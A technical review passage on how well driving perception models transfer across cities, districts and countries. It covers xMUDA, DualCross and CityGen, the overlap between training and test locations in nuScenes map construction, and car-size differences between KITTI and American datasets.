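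In one experiment, detectors were trained on 15,695 labelled keyframes from Boston and tested on the 2,929 validation keyframes from Singapore. Another 9,665 unlabelled Singapore keyframes were used for adaptation. In a second experiment, detectors were trained on daytime scenes from both cities and tested on night scenes.

One network takes the front camera image and another takes the lidar points. Each network labels the points by itself, and a combined prediction averages their class probabilities. In xMUDA, the networks also learn from each other:

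1. Each network gets a second output, which has to predict the class probabilities that the other network gives to the same point.
2. Training penalises the difference between this guess and the other network's actual output. This needs no human labels, so it also works on images and scans from Singapore.
3. Self-training on the Singapore data follows, with new networks trained from scratch.

The penalty in step 2 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P(c) is the probability that one network gives to class c and Q(c) is the other network's guess, it equals

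D = Σ P(c) × log [P(c) / Q(c)]

with the sum over all classes. Suppose the lidar network gives a point a 90% probability of being a vehicle and 10% of being background, and the camera network guesses 50% for each. The penalty is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. It is zero if the guess is also 90% and 10%.

The separate output matters because the sensors pick up different things. If both networks had to make the same main prediction, each could reduce the penalty by ignoring whatever only its own sensor shows. When Jaritz and colleagues used a single output and gave the penalty a large weight, performance fell sharply.

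These are the mIoU scores:

| Model | Singapore: camera | Singapore: lidar | Singapore: both | Night: camera | Night: lidar | Night: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 53.4 | 46.5 | 61.3 | 42.2 | 41.2 | 47.8 |
| Self-training alone | 55.5 | 51.8 | 61.5 | 43.7 | 45.1 | 48.6 |
| xMUDA with self-training | 61.1 | 54.1 | 63.2 | 47.1 | 46.7 | 50.8 |
| Fully supervised | 66.4 | 63.8 | 71.6 | 48.6 | 47.1 | 55.2 |

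In Singapore, the source-only models score 13.0 points below the fully supervised models with the camera, 17.3 with lidar and 10.3 with both. The source-only models had 62% more labelled keyframes, so a shortage of training data can't explain the gap. The cars and sensor layout were also the same. This is some of the best evidence that a change of city alone causes a large drop in score.

Darkness probably explains only a small part of the 17.3-point gap. In the day-to-night experiment, the lidar network trained only on daytime data scored 5.9 points below the fully supervised one. A loss of that size on the 21% of Singapore test keyframes recorded at night would account for only about 1 of the 17.3 points. The same calculation gives a similar result for the camera. However, the 5.9-point figure may understate the effect of darkness, because the fully supervised model had only 2,779 night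 keyframes to train on. Jaritz and colleagues mixed these half and half with daytime keyframes to prevent overfitting.

Lidar loses more than the camera, possibly because some vehicles differ in shape between the two cities, even though cars are much the same. Jaritz and colleagues give the example of delivery motorcycles with a storage box on the back, which are common in Singapore but not in the United States. Their 3D shape can resemble a larger vehicle, while the camera image still shows a motorcycle. The camera network may also have lost less because it started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of web photos, and so had already learned from more varied images.

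xMUDA closes 59% of the gap for the camera and 44% for lidar, but only 18% for the combined prediction. One possible explanation is that networks trained to predict each other's output make more similar mistakes, so averaging them helps less. A single network that combines both sensors did better. It rose from 59.9 to 66.6 with xMUDA, which is 54% of the gap to its fully supervised score of 72.2. Most of that gain came from self-training, which reached 65.2 without the mutual prediction.

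Newer methods get higher scores on the same pair of cities. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *UniD-Shift*, report 74.5 with both sensors, compared with 69.4 for xMUDA. That xMUDA score is 6 points higher than in its own paper, probably because nuScenes later added class labels for individual lidar points. The 74.5 therefore doesn't show that UniD-Shift beats the fully supervised score of 71.6. The lead over xMUDA is also a bit uncertain, because the table gives xMUDA and an older method the same three scores, which may be a copying mistake. UniD-Shift's image network builds on Segment Anything, a large pre-trained segmentation model, so some of the progress probably comes from pre-training, as on ACDC.

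### Drawing a map from camera images

DualCross is a method for a different task, in which a model uses the six camera images to draw an overhead map of the car's surroundings. The map covers 100 by 100 metres in half-metre cells, and the model marks vehicles, road and lane markings on it. A mistake in distance puts an object in the wrong cell, so the task tests how well the model judges depth as well as how well it recognises things.

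The starting point is LSS (Lift, Splat, Shoot), which estimates the probability of each of a range of distances for every pixel. It spreads each pixel's features along the line of sight according to these probabilities, averages the features that land in each map cell, and labels the map.

DualCross trains LSS with help from lidar, which it no longer needs once the model is in use. A teacher model gets the true distances from lidar, and the camera model learns to produce the same map features. The camera model also goes through adversarial training on source and target data. Only the source data has labels and lidar. These are the IoU scores for each type of change:

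| Trained on | Tested on | Model | Vehicles | Road | Lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Rain | LSS | 27.8 | 71.0 | 16.8 |
| Dry | Rain | DualCross | 29.6 | 71.9 | 19.5 |
| Boston | Singapore | LSS | 17.6 | 38.2 | 10.6 |
| Boston | Singapore | DualCross | 20.5 | 43.1 | 15.6 |
| Day | Night | LSS | 6.7 | 41.2 | 7.1 |
| Day | Night | DualCross | 17.0 | 51.8 | 16.9 |

The table has no fully supervised scores, so it can't show how much each change lowers performance, but the differences between rows are still large enough to be informative. LSS does far better in rain than in the other two tests, although it was trained only on dry scenes. This fits the small losses that Caesar and colleagues found, though the same reservation about what nuScenes counts as rain applies.

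LSS is much worse at finding vehicles at night than in Singapore, but slightly worse at drawing the road in Singapore than at night. The day-to-night model probably did better on roads because it had trained on daytime scenes from both cities (284 of its 751 training scenes came from Singapore), which may have included the test roads. The other model trained only in Boston. It also had less than half as many training scenes (350), which may have lowered its score.

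Boston and Singapore drive on opposite sides of the road, but this may matter less than one would expect because Man and colleagues flipped some training images left to right, a common way to add variety. A flipped image of a Boston street shows traffic on the left, as in Singapore, but it can't add Singapore's road markings, plants or types of vehicle.

Much of the loss at night seems to come from misjudged distances. In a separate test, Man and colleagues took the distances from a fixed, pre-trained depth model and scored only the recognition of vehicles. The unadapted model had an IoU of 27.5% at night, compared with 6.7% on the full task. If the two scores are comparable, LSS still recognises many vehicles in the dark but puts them in the wrong place. This would also explain why lidar is useful during training. But when Man and colleagues used lidar to correct the model's distance estimates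 and changed nothing else, the IoU fell slightly, to 6.4%.

Darkness also complicates adaptation to Singapore. A simple adversarial method, without lidar, lowered the vehicle IoU from 17.6% to 13.0%. Man and colleagues attribute the drop to the mixture of day and night scenes in the target data, which interferes with the network trained to distinguish the two cities. When they adapted the model in two stages, first to the new city and then to all the Singapore scenes, the IoU rose to 18.8%. This improvement shows that the mixture is part of the explanation, but it may not be all of it, since adversarial methods also did badly on ACDC.

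### From Singapore to Boston

In *CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose CityTransfer, a benchmark in which models train on scenes from Singapore and are tested on scenes from Boston. It covers three camera-only tasks: 3D detection with StreamPETR, map segmentation with CVT, and planning the car's path with UniAD. The reference models train on all of nuScenes.

Qian and colleagues also present CityGen, a method for creating artificial training images. A generative model uses the lanes and 3D boxes of an existing scene to create new camera images in the style of Boston, guided by text descriptions of unlabelled Boston images. The road layout and objects stay in place, so the existing labels still apply. The perception models train first on these images and then on real ones from Singapore.

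Map IoU in the table is the higher of the two versions that Qian and colleagues report. The path error is the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took.

| Model | mAP | NDS | Map IoU | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all of nuScenes | 16.5 | 34.8 | 76.0 | 0.87 m |
| Trained on Singapore | 10.2 | 28.1 | 43.5 | 1.05 m |
| Singapore and CityGen images | 13.1 | 34.0 | 50.8 | 0.98 m |
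| Same, with 50% of the real data | 12.5 | 33.2 | 48.8 | 1.12 m |
| Same, with 20% of the real data | 11.2 | 32.4 | 47.9 | 1.15 m |

Without the Boston data, detection mAP is 38% lower and map IoU is 43% lower. The test scenes are all from daytime, so darkness in them can't be the cause. But the reference models have several advantages besides having trained on data from the test city.

The reference models had 28,130 training keyframes, compared with 12,435 for the Singapore models. The ratio is 2.7 to 1 for daytime keyframes, which are more relevant to Boston. A fairer reference model would be trained on 12,435 keyframes from Boston, or on the same number drawn from both cities.

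The last two rows suggest that the amount of data isn't the main cause of the gaps between the first two rows, which are 6.3 points in mAP and 32.5 in map IoU. With CityGen images, halving the real data lowers mAP by only 0.6 points and map IoU by 2.1. The artificial images may make up for some of the missing data, so a model without them would probably lose more. Still, a smaller training set seems unlikely to account for most of the 32.5-point gap in map IoU.

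It is also unclear whether the reference models trained on the test scenes. Qian and colleagues write that they test on all Boston scenes, but elsewhere describe the Boston test set as held out. If they used every labelled Boston scene, the reference models had trained on about 84% of the test keyframes. The detector's score of 16.5 is some evidence against this, since a detector should score much higher on scenes it has trained on. The map score of 76.0 is more suspicious. Even if the reference model had not trained on the test scenes, it may have trained on others from many of the same streets.

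The low detection scores are a problem. MonoDIS, which uses single camera images, had an mAP of 30.4 on the official test set in 2019. StreamPETR is newer and uses several cameras and earlier frames, so a score of 16.5 after training on all of nuScenes suggests that something went wrong in training or testing, or that the test differs from the usual one. We may not be able to learn much about a good detector from the gap between two weak ones.

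DualCross, by Man and colleagues, also tested camera detectors trained in Singapore on scenes from Boston, which gives an independent check on CityTransfer. MonoDistill, a rival method that also learns from lidar during training, scored 16.5 mAP in that test, 52% below its 34.3 on nuScenes without a change of city. DualCross itself scored 22.5 in Boston and about 35 without the change, even though it had adapted to unlabelled Boston images. These detectors are much stronger than the one in CityTransfer, but their relative losses are about as large or larger. The scores without a change of city probably also come from models that had more training data and were tested on scenes from both cities. I would therefore trust the direction of the CityTransfer result but not its exact size.

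CityGen changes only the look of a city, not its layout, so its results help to separate the effects of the two. It closes 46% of the gap in mAP but only 23% of the gap in map IoU. When Qian and colleagues used descriptions of Singapore to create the images, mAP still rose from 10.2 to 11.2, so about a third of the gain in detection came without any Boston style. The larger gap that remains on maps could mean that the source-only model performed poorly on the shape of Boston's roads, or that the reference model had already been trained on those roads.

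### Planning a path in the other city

Models that plan the car's path from camera images also do worse in a new city. In *RoCA*, Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025) tested SparseDrive, which plans the next three seconds. After training in Boston, SparseDrive planned paths in Singapore that were on average 0.90 metres from the human driver's. Fine-tuning with Singapore data lowered this error to 0.54 metres, but using a random 5% of that data hardly helped, leaving it at 0.89 metres. For a model trained in Singapore and tested in Boston, fine-tuning lowered the error from 1.01 to 0.67 metres. RoCA, a method that compares each scene with learned examples of driving situations, reached 0.71 metres in Singapore without human driving paths from that city. These errors are only a rough guide to safety, because a different path can be just as safe as the driver's, and the car never drives the planned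 path. SparseDrive's collision rate in Singapore fell from 0.174% to 0.114% with fine-tuning, but on about 2,900 validation keyframes this is a difference of roughly two keyframes, too few to show whether the planned paths became safer.

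## Roads that appear in both the training and the test data

The official nuScenes split puts each 20-second scene entirely into the training, validation or test set. But the cars drove the same streets many times, so a test scene can show a street that the training data also shows from almost the same spot, recorded on another drive.

Overlap between training and test roads matters most for tasks where the correct answer at a given place stays the same from one drive to the next. In online map construction, for example, a model draws the lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings around the car from its current sensor data, without a stored map. A network can score well by recognising a building or traffic sign and reproducing the lines it learned for that place. This is of little use on new streets, and the car could use a stored map on familiar streets.

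### Measuring the overlap

Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, measured how far each validation and test sample is from the nearest training sample. They did this for nuScenes and for Argoverse 2, a larger dataset from six American cities that covers about 17 square kilometres, compared with 5 for nuScenes. These are the shares of samples within 5 metres of a training sample:

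| Dataset and split | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, original | 79.4% | 85.5% |
| nuScenes, separated | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Argoverse 2, original | 45.0% | 41.9% |
| Argoverse 2, separated | 0.0% | 0.0% |

*StreamMapNet* (2024), which presents a mapping model, measures overlap by area instead. It counts everything within 30 metres of the car and finds that 85% of the validation area in nuScenes, and 54% in Argoverse 2, also appears in the training data.

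Lilja and colleagues made the separated splits by drawing regions on the city maps by hand. They assigned about 70% of the samples to training and 15% each to validation and testing. Every set contains parts of every city, with a similar mix of residential, commercial and industrial areas. In nuScenes, they also balanced rain and night samples across the sets. When a nuScenes scene crossed a border between regions, they cut it in two. The sets still overlap slightly at these borders, but this has little effect. Removing all validation and test samples within 60 metres of a training sample changed the score of MapTRv2, one of the mapping models, by at most 0.4 points.

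### How far the mapping models fell

The usual score for these maps is also called mAP, but it compares lines instead of boxes. A predicted line counts as correct if its Chamfer distance from the true line is below a limit, and the score averages over limits of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. For a predicted line with points P and a true line with points Q, the distance is

d(P, Q) = ½ × (average distance from each point in P to the nearest point in Q + average distance from each point in Q to the nearest point in P)

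A kerb drawn 0.8 metres too far left therefore counts as a miss at the first limit and a hit at the other two.

Lilja and colleagues trained and tested each model on both splits. These are the mAP scores on the test sets:

| Model | nuScenes, original | nuScenes, separated | Argoverse 2, original | Argoverse 2, separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VectorMapNet | 54.8 | 18.2 | 42.0 | 32.9 |
| MapTR, small network | 42.4 | 11.1 | | |
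| MapTR | 59.9 | 19.7 | 62.1 | 48.2 |
| MapTRv2 | 72.7 | 26.2 | 65.3 | 55.2 |
| MapTRv2 with lidar | 65.8 | 20.1 | | |
| MapTRv2, 3D map | | | 62.1 | 52.6 |
| StreamMapNet | 74.4 | 27.9 | 60.8 | 52.6 |

The models lose 31 to 47 points on nuScenes and 8 to 14 on Argoverse 2. The losses are smaller on the nuScenes validation sets, at 23 to 37 points, mainly because the original scores are lower there. Scores also fall sharply for models that label the cells of an overhead grid instead of drawing lines. For example, HDMapNet's IoU on the nuScenes test set falls from 38.8% to 21.2%.

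Argoverse 2 started with less overlap, which probably explains part of its smaller drop in performance. Lilja and colleagues also conclude that nuScenes is too small for training current mapping models. *Mapping like a Skeptic* (2025), a paper on another mapping method, suggests that Argoverse 2's six cities give more variety than nuScenes' two. The experiments don't separate the effects of overlap, dataset size and variety.

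Another experiment shows that the original split favors models trained on more images of the same roads. Only the keyframes in nuScenes have object labels, but the stored map provides road labels for every frame with a known position, so Lilja and colleagues could train MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same drives, with about the same number of training steps. Its test score rose from 72.7 to 87.5 on the original split, but only from 26.2 to 26.9 on the separated one. Adding the validation streets to the separated training set made it only about 20% larger but improved the score more, to 28.7.

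The models rank in much the same order on the separated split, but some design choices look less useful. Training MapTRv2 to estimate depth as an extra task improved its nuScenes validation score by 3.2 points on the original split and by 0.6 on the separated one.

### Place memory or harder roads?

The original and separated test sets contain different scenes, so the falls in the table could partly reflect harder or less familiar road layouts.

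*AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) reports scores inside and outside the area covered by training for a model that adds aerial photos to the car's camera images. The model scores 84.4 on the original nuScenes validation set. On the part of that set outside the training area, it scores 54.0, almost the same as its 54.7 on a separated split. For a larger map of 100 by 50 metres, it scores 90.1 inside the training area and 39.3 outside it. The groups outside the training area contain only a few hundred samples, but the differences are very large.

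Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, used NAVSIM, a benchmark for planning a car's path in which 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They trained one version of each model on the original split and another on a separated split, then tested both on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither version had trained on.

DiffusionDrive, one of the planners, scored 87.5 out of 100 when trained on the original data and 81.4 when trained on the separated data. The gap was 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed within 5 metres in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. The two training sets also differ in their mix of cities, but this seems to have had a small effect, since a model without sensors lost only 1.5 points.

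DiffusionDrive also draws a map, where the difference was much larger. Its IoU for lane centre lines was 33.7% with the original training data and 11.6% with the separated data. The version trained on the original data drew hidden parts of the road almost as well as visible ones (65.4% and 65.9%). It used only current sensor data, so it must have learned much of the hidden layout from earlier drives.

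Poh and colleagues report that Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about planning. Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the NAVSIM training data and found no drop for DrivoR, another planner, on a test that includes computer-rendered views of recorded places. When Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment with DiffusionDrive and a second planner on the original recordings, both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. Both results could be right if memory helps less on rendered views, but the two studies also used different planners. Removing Pittsburgh also takes away all the models' examples of how the city's roads look, so the experiment tests more than memory of individual streets.

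Models may also do better in new places when the road shapes are familiar. In *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping*, Hubbertz, Han and Meisen (2026) tried to separate this effect from that of familiar locations. They divided the original nuScenes validation samples into those within 5 metres of a training sample and those farther away, then selected samples from each group so that both were equally similar to the training data in road layout. Median error was 25% higher on the farther samples for MapTRv2 and 57% higher for another model, MapQR.

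By comparison, MapTRv2's median error more than doubles from the original split to Lilja's. Unfamiliar road shapes may therefore cause a good part of the fall in performance. But the matching probably also removes the clearest cases of memorised places, because a sample one metre from a training sample has almost the same layout, and few distant places match any training layout that closely.

### A new street, a new district or a new city

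Several groups have divided nuScenes by district instead of by street:

| Split | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Lilja, near | Parts of Boston and all three Singapore districts | Other parts of the same districts |
| Lilja, far A | Boston, One-North | Queenstown, Holland Village |
| Lilja, far B | Boston, Queenstown, Holland Village | One-North |
| UniFusion | Boston, One-North (inferred) | Queenstown, Holland Village (inferred) |
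| PreSight | Boston, Queenstown | One-North, Holland Village |

*UniFusion* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes training in Queenstown and Holland Village and testing in One-North and Boston, the reverse of what the table lists. However, it reports 26,093 training and 8,056 validation keyframes, and Boston alone has more than 18,000, too many for the validation set. The two sets of districts must have been swapped in the description, so the split is the same as Lilja's far A.

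In Argoverse 2, the far splits by Lilja and colleagues test models in separate cities, holding out Miami, Pittsburgh or the other four cities. They describe their nuScenes far splits the same way, but these test a new district rather than a new city. All the nuScenes district splits include part of Singapore in training, so the models have already learned from left-hand traffic and Singapore's road markings. Testing a new city in nuScenes requires training only in Boston or only in Singapore, as in the experiments with xMUDA and CityTransfer.

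MapTRv2's scores give a rough idea of what each step costs. The first two columns average the validation and test scores, and the last averages over the far splits:

| Dataset | Original split | New streets | New districts or cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 67.1 | 26.5 | 21.4 |
| Argoverse 2 | 66.5 | 54.2 | 45.5 |

On nuScenes, scores fall by 41 points when the model is tested on new streets, and by only 5 more when it is tested in a new district. One reason for the small second drop may be that the score is already too low to fall much further. On Argoverse 2, new streets lower the score by 12 points and a new city lowers it by another 9, so the change of city matters more there than the nuScenes result would suggest.

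Qin and colleagues found similar losses with their own model. Its map IoU fell from 57.4% on the original split to 25.6% on the district split with a large image network, and from 53.6% to 26.5% with a smaller one. The large network was 3.8 percentage points better on the original split but 0.9 points worse in new districts, which they take as a sign of overfitting.

Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2024) designed the split in *PreSight* to measure how much a car gains from earlier drives through a district for which it has no labels. They set aside a third of the scenes from One-North and Holland Village as earlier drives, built a 3D reconstruction from those camera images and gave it to the mapping model as an extra input. They tested the model on the other two thirds. The reconstruction raised StreamMapNet's mAP from 11.1 to 25.7 and MapTR's from 7.7 to 23.1. These scores aren't comparable with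 Lilja's, because the maps here cover 100 by 50 metres and Lilja's cover 60 by 30.

Remembering a place therefore helps if the car has been there before. PreSight supplies this memory as a separate input, so researchers can measure how much it adds and build a new one for another district. On the original nuScenes split, the memory is hidden in the network's weights and can be mistaken for an ability to read unfamiliar roads. It may also inflate other fully supervised scores in the comparisons between Boston and Singapore, as with CityTransfer's maps.

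### Object detection

Moving objects are mostly new on each drive, even on a street in the training data. *Polymap* (2025), a paper on map construction, therefore states that overlap does not affect object detection or tracking. *MapLightning* (2026) claims only that overlap is less of a problem for moving objects. It keeps the original nuScenes split for detection and uses Lilja's split for maps.

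PreSight offers some support for this view. Yuan and colleagues also tested occupancy prediction, in which a model labels each small block of space around the car. With the reconstruction from earlier drives, BEVDet's mIoU on fixed classes such as road, sidewalk and vegetation rose from 38.2% to 50.5%. On the other classes, mainly vehicles and people, it stayed at 24.4%. But they had removed vehicles and people from the reconstruction, and the experiment tested the effect of adding it, not what a detector memorises during training.

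Poh and colleagues come closest to measuring this directly. They trained SparseDrive on the original nuScenes split and on a slightly modified version of Lilja's. Detection mAP fell from 41.8 on the original split to 32.8 on the other, and NDS fell from 52.5 to 44.4. The relative drop in detection mAP is 22%, compared with about 60% for the maps that the same model produces.

The 22% loss is larger than one would expect if overlap made no difference. Training on the same background could help a detector tell a pedestrian from a post or judge a car's distance. Traffic cones, barriers and parked cars may also stay in place between drives. But the test scenes differ between the two splits, so the loss may partly reflect harder scenes. The same-scene method that Poh and colleagues used for planning would settle this if someone applied it to detection.

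An older result from KITTI also suggests that overlap is only part of the problem. Simonelli, Rota Bulò and colleagues (2020), in *Are we Missing Confidence in Pseudo-LiDAR Methods for Monocular 3D Object Detection?*, studied detectors that first estimate the distance to each pixel and then convert the image into 3D points. The images used to train the distance estimates overlapped with the detection validation set. Simonelli and colleagues replaced them with images taken at least 200 metres from the validation images, but the detectors still scored up to 10 AP higher on the validation set than on the test set. The usual gap for detectors that work directly on the image was 3 to 5 AP.

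### Which splits researchers use now

Separated splits have become common in map construction, but no single split is standard. *MapLightning* and *SDTagNet* (2025) use Lilja's, while *Mapping like a Skeptic* uses *StreamMapNet*'s. The choice affects the score. Hubbertz and colleagues got an mAP of 25.0 for MapTRv2 on Lilja's nuScenes split and 28.5 on StreamMapNet's. On Argoverse 2, the scores were 49.5 and 57.6. They attribute the difference to more varied road layouts in StreamMapNet's training sets.

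Researchers still use the original split to compare their results with older work. *ReSMap* (2026), which adds satellite images, reports 84.9 mAP on it and also gives results on a separated split. Extra inputs like these may increase the effect of the overlap, because they can help a model recognise where it is. *SDTagNet* reports that adding ordinary navigation maps increases overfitting to known places when the training and test roads overlap.

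Some datasets separated training and test locations from the start, including Cityscapes, ACDC and the first Argoverse dataset, though not Argoverse's larger successor. Memorised streets are therefore unlikely to explain segmentation scores on Cityscapes or ACDC. Assigning whole routes to different sets doesn't always separate the locations. *BhopalMLS* (2026), a lidar dataset from a compact district in India, divides its data by survey route, but 35% of the test route still lies within 5 metres of a training route.

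## Moving a model to another country

The tests between Boston and Singapore used data recorded with the same sensors in both cities. Most tests of a model in a new country use datasets from different organisations, so the sensors and labelling rules change along with the country.

PointRCNN's poor transfer from the German KITTI data to nuScenes was one result of a larger comparison. Wang and colleagues trained the detector on each of five datasets and tested it on all five. The other three datasets, Argoverse, Lyft and Waymo, come from cities in the United States. To make the scores comparable, the researchers kept only cars in view of the front camera and within 70 metres, and defined difficulty by distance in metres instead of height in pixels. These are the APs for cars in 3D, at the middle level of difficulty and with an IoU threshold of 0.7:

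| Trained on | KITTI | Argoverse | nuScenes | Lyft | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 68.9 | 22.3 | 8.3 | 33.7 | 12.3 |
| Argoverse | 31.4 | 44.2 | 11.8 | 42.1 | 35.1 |
| nuScenes | 10.7 | 17.1 | 21.2 | 25.0 | 30.8 |
| Lyft | 34.3 | 35.3 | 12.3 | 65.5 | 53.2 |
| Waymo | 13.2 | 29.8 | 13.7 | 53.8 | 67.9 |

Detectors lose much more accuracy when moved between Germany and the United States than between American datasets. Excluding nuScenes, where every detector scores poorly, a detector trained on one American dataset scores on average 18 points lower on another than a detector trained on that other dataset. Between KITTI, which was recorded in Germany, and the American datasets, the average gap is 40 points. Newer designs have the same problem. *Revisiting Cross-Domain Problem for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2024) tested convolutional and transformer detectors on KITTI, Waymo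 and nuScenes, and all of them failed in a similar way.

### Boxes of the wrong size

Detectors trained on the other datasets did find most of the cars in KITTI, but their boxes were only roughly in the right place and fitted badly. When Wang and colleagues lowered the IoU threshold below 0.4, these detectors did about as well as the one trained on KITTI.

Lidar usually hits only the sides of a car that face the sensor. The detector has to guess how far the car extends beyond them, and it learns to guess from the cars in its training data. These are the average labelled dimensions in metres:

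| Dataset | Length | Width | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 3.89 | 1.62 | 1.53 |
| Argoverse | 4.51 | 1.96 | 1.69 |
| nuScenes | 4.64 | 1.96 | 1.73 |
| Lyft | 4.73 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| Waymo | 4.80 | 2.11 | 1.79 |

Suppose a detector trained in Germany predicts a box for a Ford F-Series pickup 5.3 metres long. The centre, heading, width and height are exactly right, but the box is only 3.6 metres long. It lies entirely inside the true box, so the IoU is 3.6 / 5.3, or 68%. That is below the 70% threshold, so the pickup counts as missed.

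For average cars, the length alone would not cause a miss, since 3.89 / 4.80 is 81%. The errors in the three dimensions multiply, however. If a detector puts a box the size of an average KITTI car at the exact position of an average Waymo car, the result is

IoU = (3.89 × 1.62 × 1.53) / (4.80 × 2.11 × 1.79) = 53%

A miss like this isn't necessarily dangerous, because a car driving behind the pickup can still brake in time if the near end of the box is right. *Detect Closer Surfaces that can be Seen* (2024) therefore proposes scoring a detector moved to a new dataset on how well it locates the surfaces nearest to the sensor.

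To measure the effect of car size, Wang and colleagues gave every detection with an IoU above 0.2 the true dimensions of the car, but kept its predicted position and heading. The AP of the Waymo detector on KITTI rose from 13.2 to 60.6, and that of the KITTI detector on Waymo from 12.3 to 63.0. The true dimensions also raise the AP of a detector tested on its own dataset, but only by 3.7 points on KITTI and 6.5 on Waymo. On Argoverse that gain is 15.9 points, so the 28.6 points that the KITTI detector gained there probably overstate the effect of moving to another country.

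### Correcting for the average car

Nobody knows the true size of each car in advance, but the average is easier to get. Wang and colleagues propose a correction called statistical normalization:

1. Subtract the average length, width and height of cars in the source data from those in the target data.
2. Add the differences to every labelled car in the source data, and stretch or shrink the lidar points inside the box to fit.
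3. Train the detector further on the altered scenes.

From KITTI to Waymo, this makes every car 91 cm longer, 49 cm wider and 26 cm taller. The next table compares the correction with fine-tuning on ten labelled scenes from the target dataset:

| Trained on | Tested on | Unchanged | Size correction | Ten labelled scenes | Fully supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Argoverse | 22.3 | 38.2 | 37.3 | 44.2 |
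| KITTI | nuScenes | 8.3 | 16.4 | 12.5 | 21.2 |
| KITTI | Lyft | 33.7 | 53.1 | 53.4 | 65.5 |
| KITTI | Waymo | 12.3 | 49.4 | 55.3 | 67.9 |
| Argoverse | KITTI | 31.4 | 40.5 | 42.8 | 68.9 |
| nuScenes | KITTI | 10.7 | 31.0 | 45.5 | 68.9 |
| Lyft | KITTI | 34.3 | 57.9 | 56.2 | 68.9 |
| Waymo | KITTI | 13.2 | 47.1 | 51.8 | 68.9 |

The correction closes 61 to 73% of the gap when a detector trained on KITTI is tested on other datasets, and 24 to 68% when detectors trained on those datasets are tested on KITTI. Between Lyft and Waymo, where cars are similar in size, it lowers the score by one or two points.

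Adjusting the finished boxes by the size difference, without further training, works badly. It lowered the Waymo detector's score on KITTI from 13.2 to 3.7. The detector already draws slightly smaller boxes around smaller cars, so subtracting the whole difference makes the boxes too small.

### Labels and sensors also differ

Wang and colleagues conclude that car size is the main obstacle, but some of the difference in size may come from the labels. They repeated the correction with sales figures, in which new cars in the United States are 75 cm longer, 14 cm wider and 26 cm taller than in Germany. In the datasets, the average differences from KITTI are 78, 37 and 20 cm. The differences in length agree well, but the difference in width is more than twice as large in the labels as in the sales figures. Annotators may have drawn looser boxes for some datasets, or included the side mirrors.

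With the sales figures, the KITTI detector scored 47.6 on Lyft but only 22.9 on Waymo, where it had scored 49.4 with the labelled averages. Wang and colleagues call these results slightly worse, which understates the drop on Waymo.

The datasets also define cars differently. Waymo puts all vehicles in one class, so a detector trained on it tends to label trucks as cars, which counts as an error on datasets that separate the two. Argoverse labels Ford F-Series pickups as cars, while nuScenes labels some of them as trucks.

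The lidars differ too. A car in Waymo has about ten times as many points as one in nuScenes. PIXOR, the second detector in the study, is sensitive to the number of points. Trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI, it had an AP of 10.0 for boxes seen from above, which rose to 23.8 when Wang and colleagues resampled the points as PointRCNN does.

*CoIn3D* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the sensor by re-rendering the nuScenes validation images to match Waymo's camera set-up, while keeping the streets and vehicles the same. A detector transferred directly to these images had an mAP of 12.6, compared with 43.6 for the reference model. A method that adjusts for the camera set-up reached 40.1, so flaws in the rendering can't explain most of the drop.

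### Size correction and pooled training since 2020

A detector can be made less dependent on car size without size figures from the target country. Yang and colleagues randomly scaled each dimension of the labelled cars by a factor between 0.75 and 1.1 during training. From Waymo to KITTI, this raised 3D AP from 27.5 to 54.7, compared with 59.2 for Wang's correction with the same detector. Wang's correction added nothing from Waymo to Lyft and closed only 1.3 points of a 17.6-point gap from Waymo to nuScenes, because it helps mainly when the cars differ in size.

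Malić, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2025), in *GBlobs*, got a larger improvement without any information about car sizes in the target data. Detectors normally receive the coordinates of each lidar point relative to the sensor. GBlobs divides space into small blocks and describes only how the points are spread within each block. For N points p with mean μ, the main part of this description is the covariance matrix

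Σ = (1/N) × sum of (p − μ)(p − μ)ᵀ

The detector then receives much the same input for a car door wherever the car is. For a detector trained on Waymo, average precision for cars in KITTI rose from 19.3 to 78.8.

Most of the benefit seems to come from removing the coordinates. In the transfer from nuScenes to KITTI, mAP over cars, pedestrians and cyclists was 21.1 with coordinates, 22.5 with coordinates and Σ, and 37.6 with Σ alone. So some of the loss that appears to come from differences in car size may come from what a detector has learned about positions relative to its own sensor, such as the usual height of a car roof. The method hardly helps from Waymo to nuScenes, raising AP for cars from 19.1 to 20.1. About 94% of the occupied blocks in nuScenes have only one or two points, too few to show a shape.

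Training on data from several countries does not guarantee success either. Malić and colleagues list an mAP of 6.4 on Waymo for MDT3D, an earlier method for training on several datasets, when trained on KITTI, nuScenes and the Chinese dataset ONCE. A standard detector trained on ONCE alone had 13.0. With GBlobs, a detector trained on the same three datasets reached 23.8, still far below the 40.2 of a standard detector trained on Waymo.

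Pooling datasets can fail, and different class definitions may be one reason. *UniFlow* (Li et al., 2025) pooled datasets to predict how each lidar point moves, a task that needs no classes. Its model beat earlier models on a truck dataset it had not been trained on. Li et al. suggest that ambiguous labels explain why simply combining datasets makes detectors worse. *Uni3D* (2023) supports this. It corrected for differences in both the data and the class definitions, and its single detector trained on Waymo, nuScenes and KITTI beat detectors trained on each dataset separately.

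### Segmentation in Rome, Rio, Tokyo and Taipei

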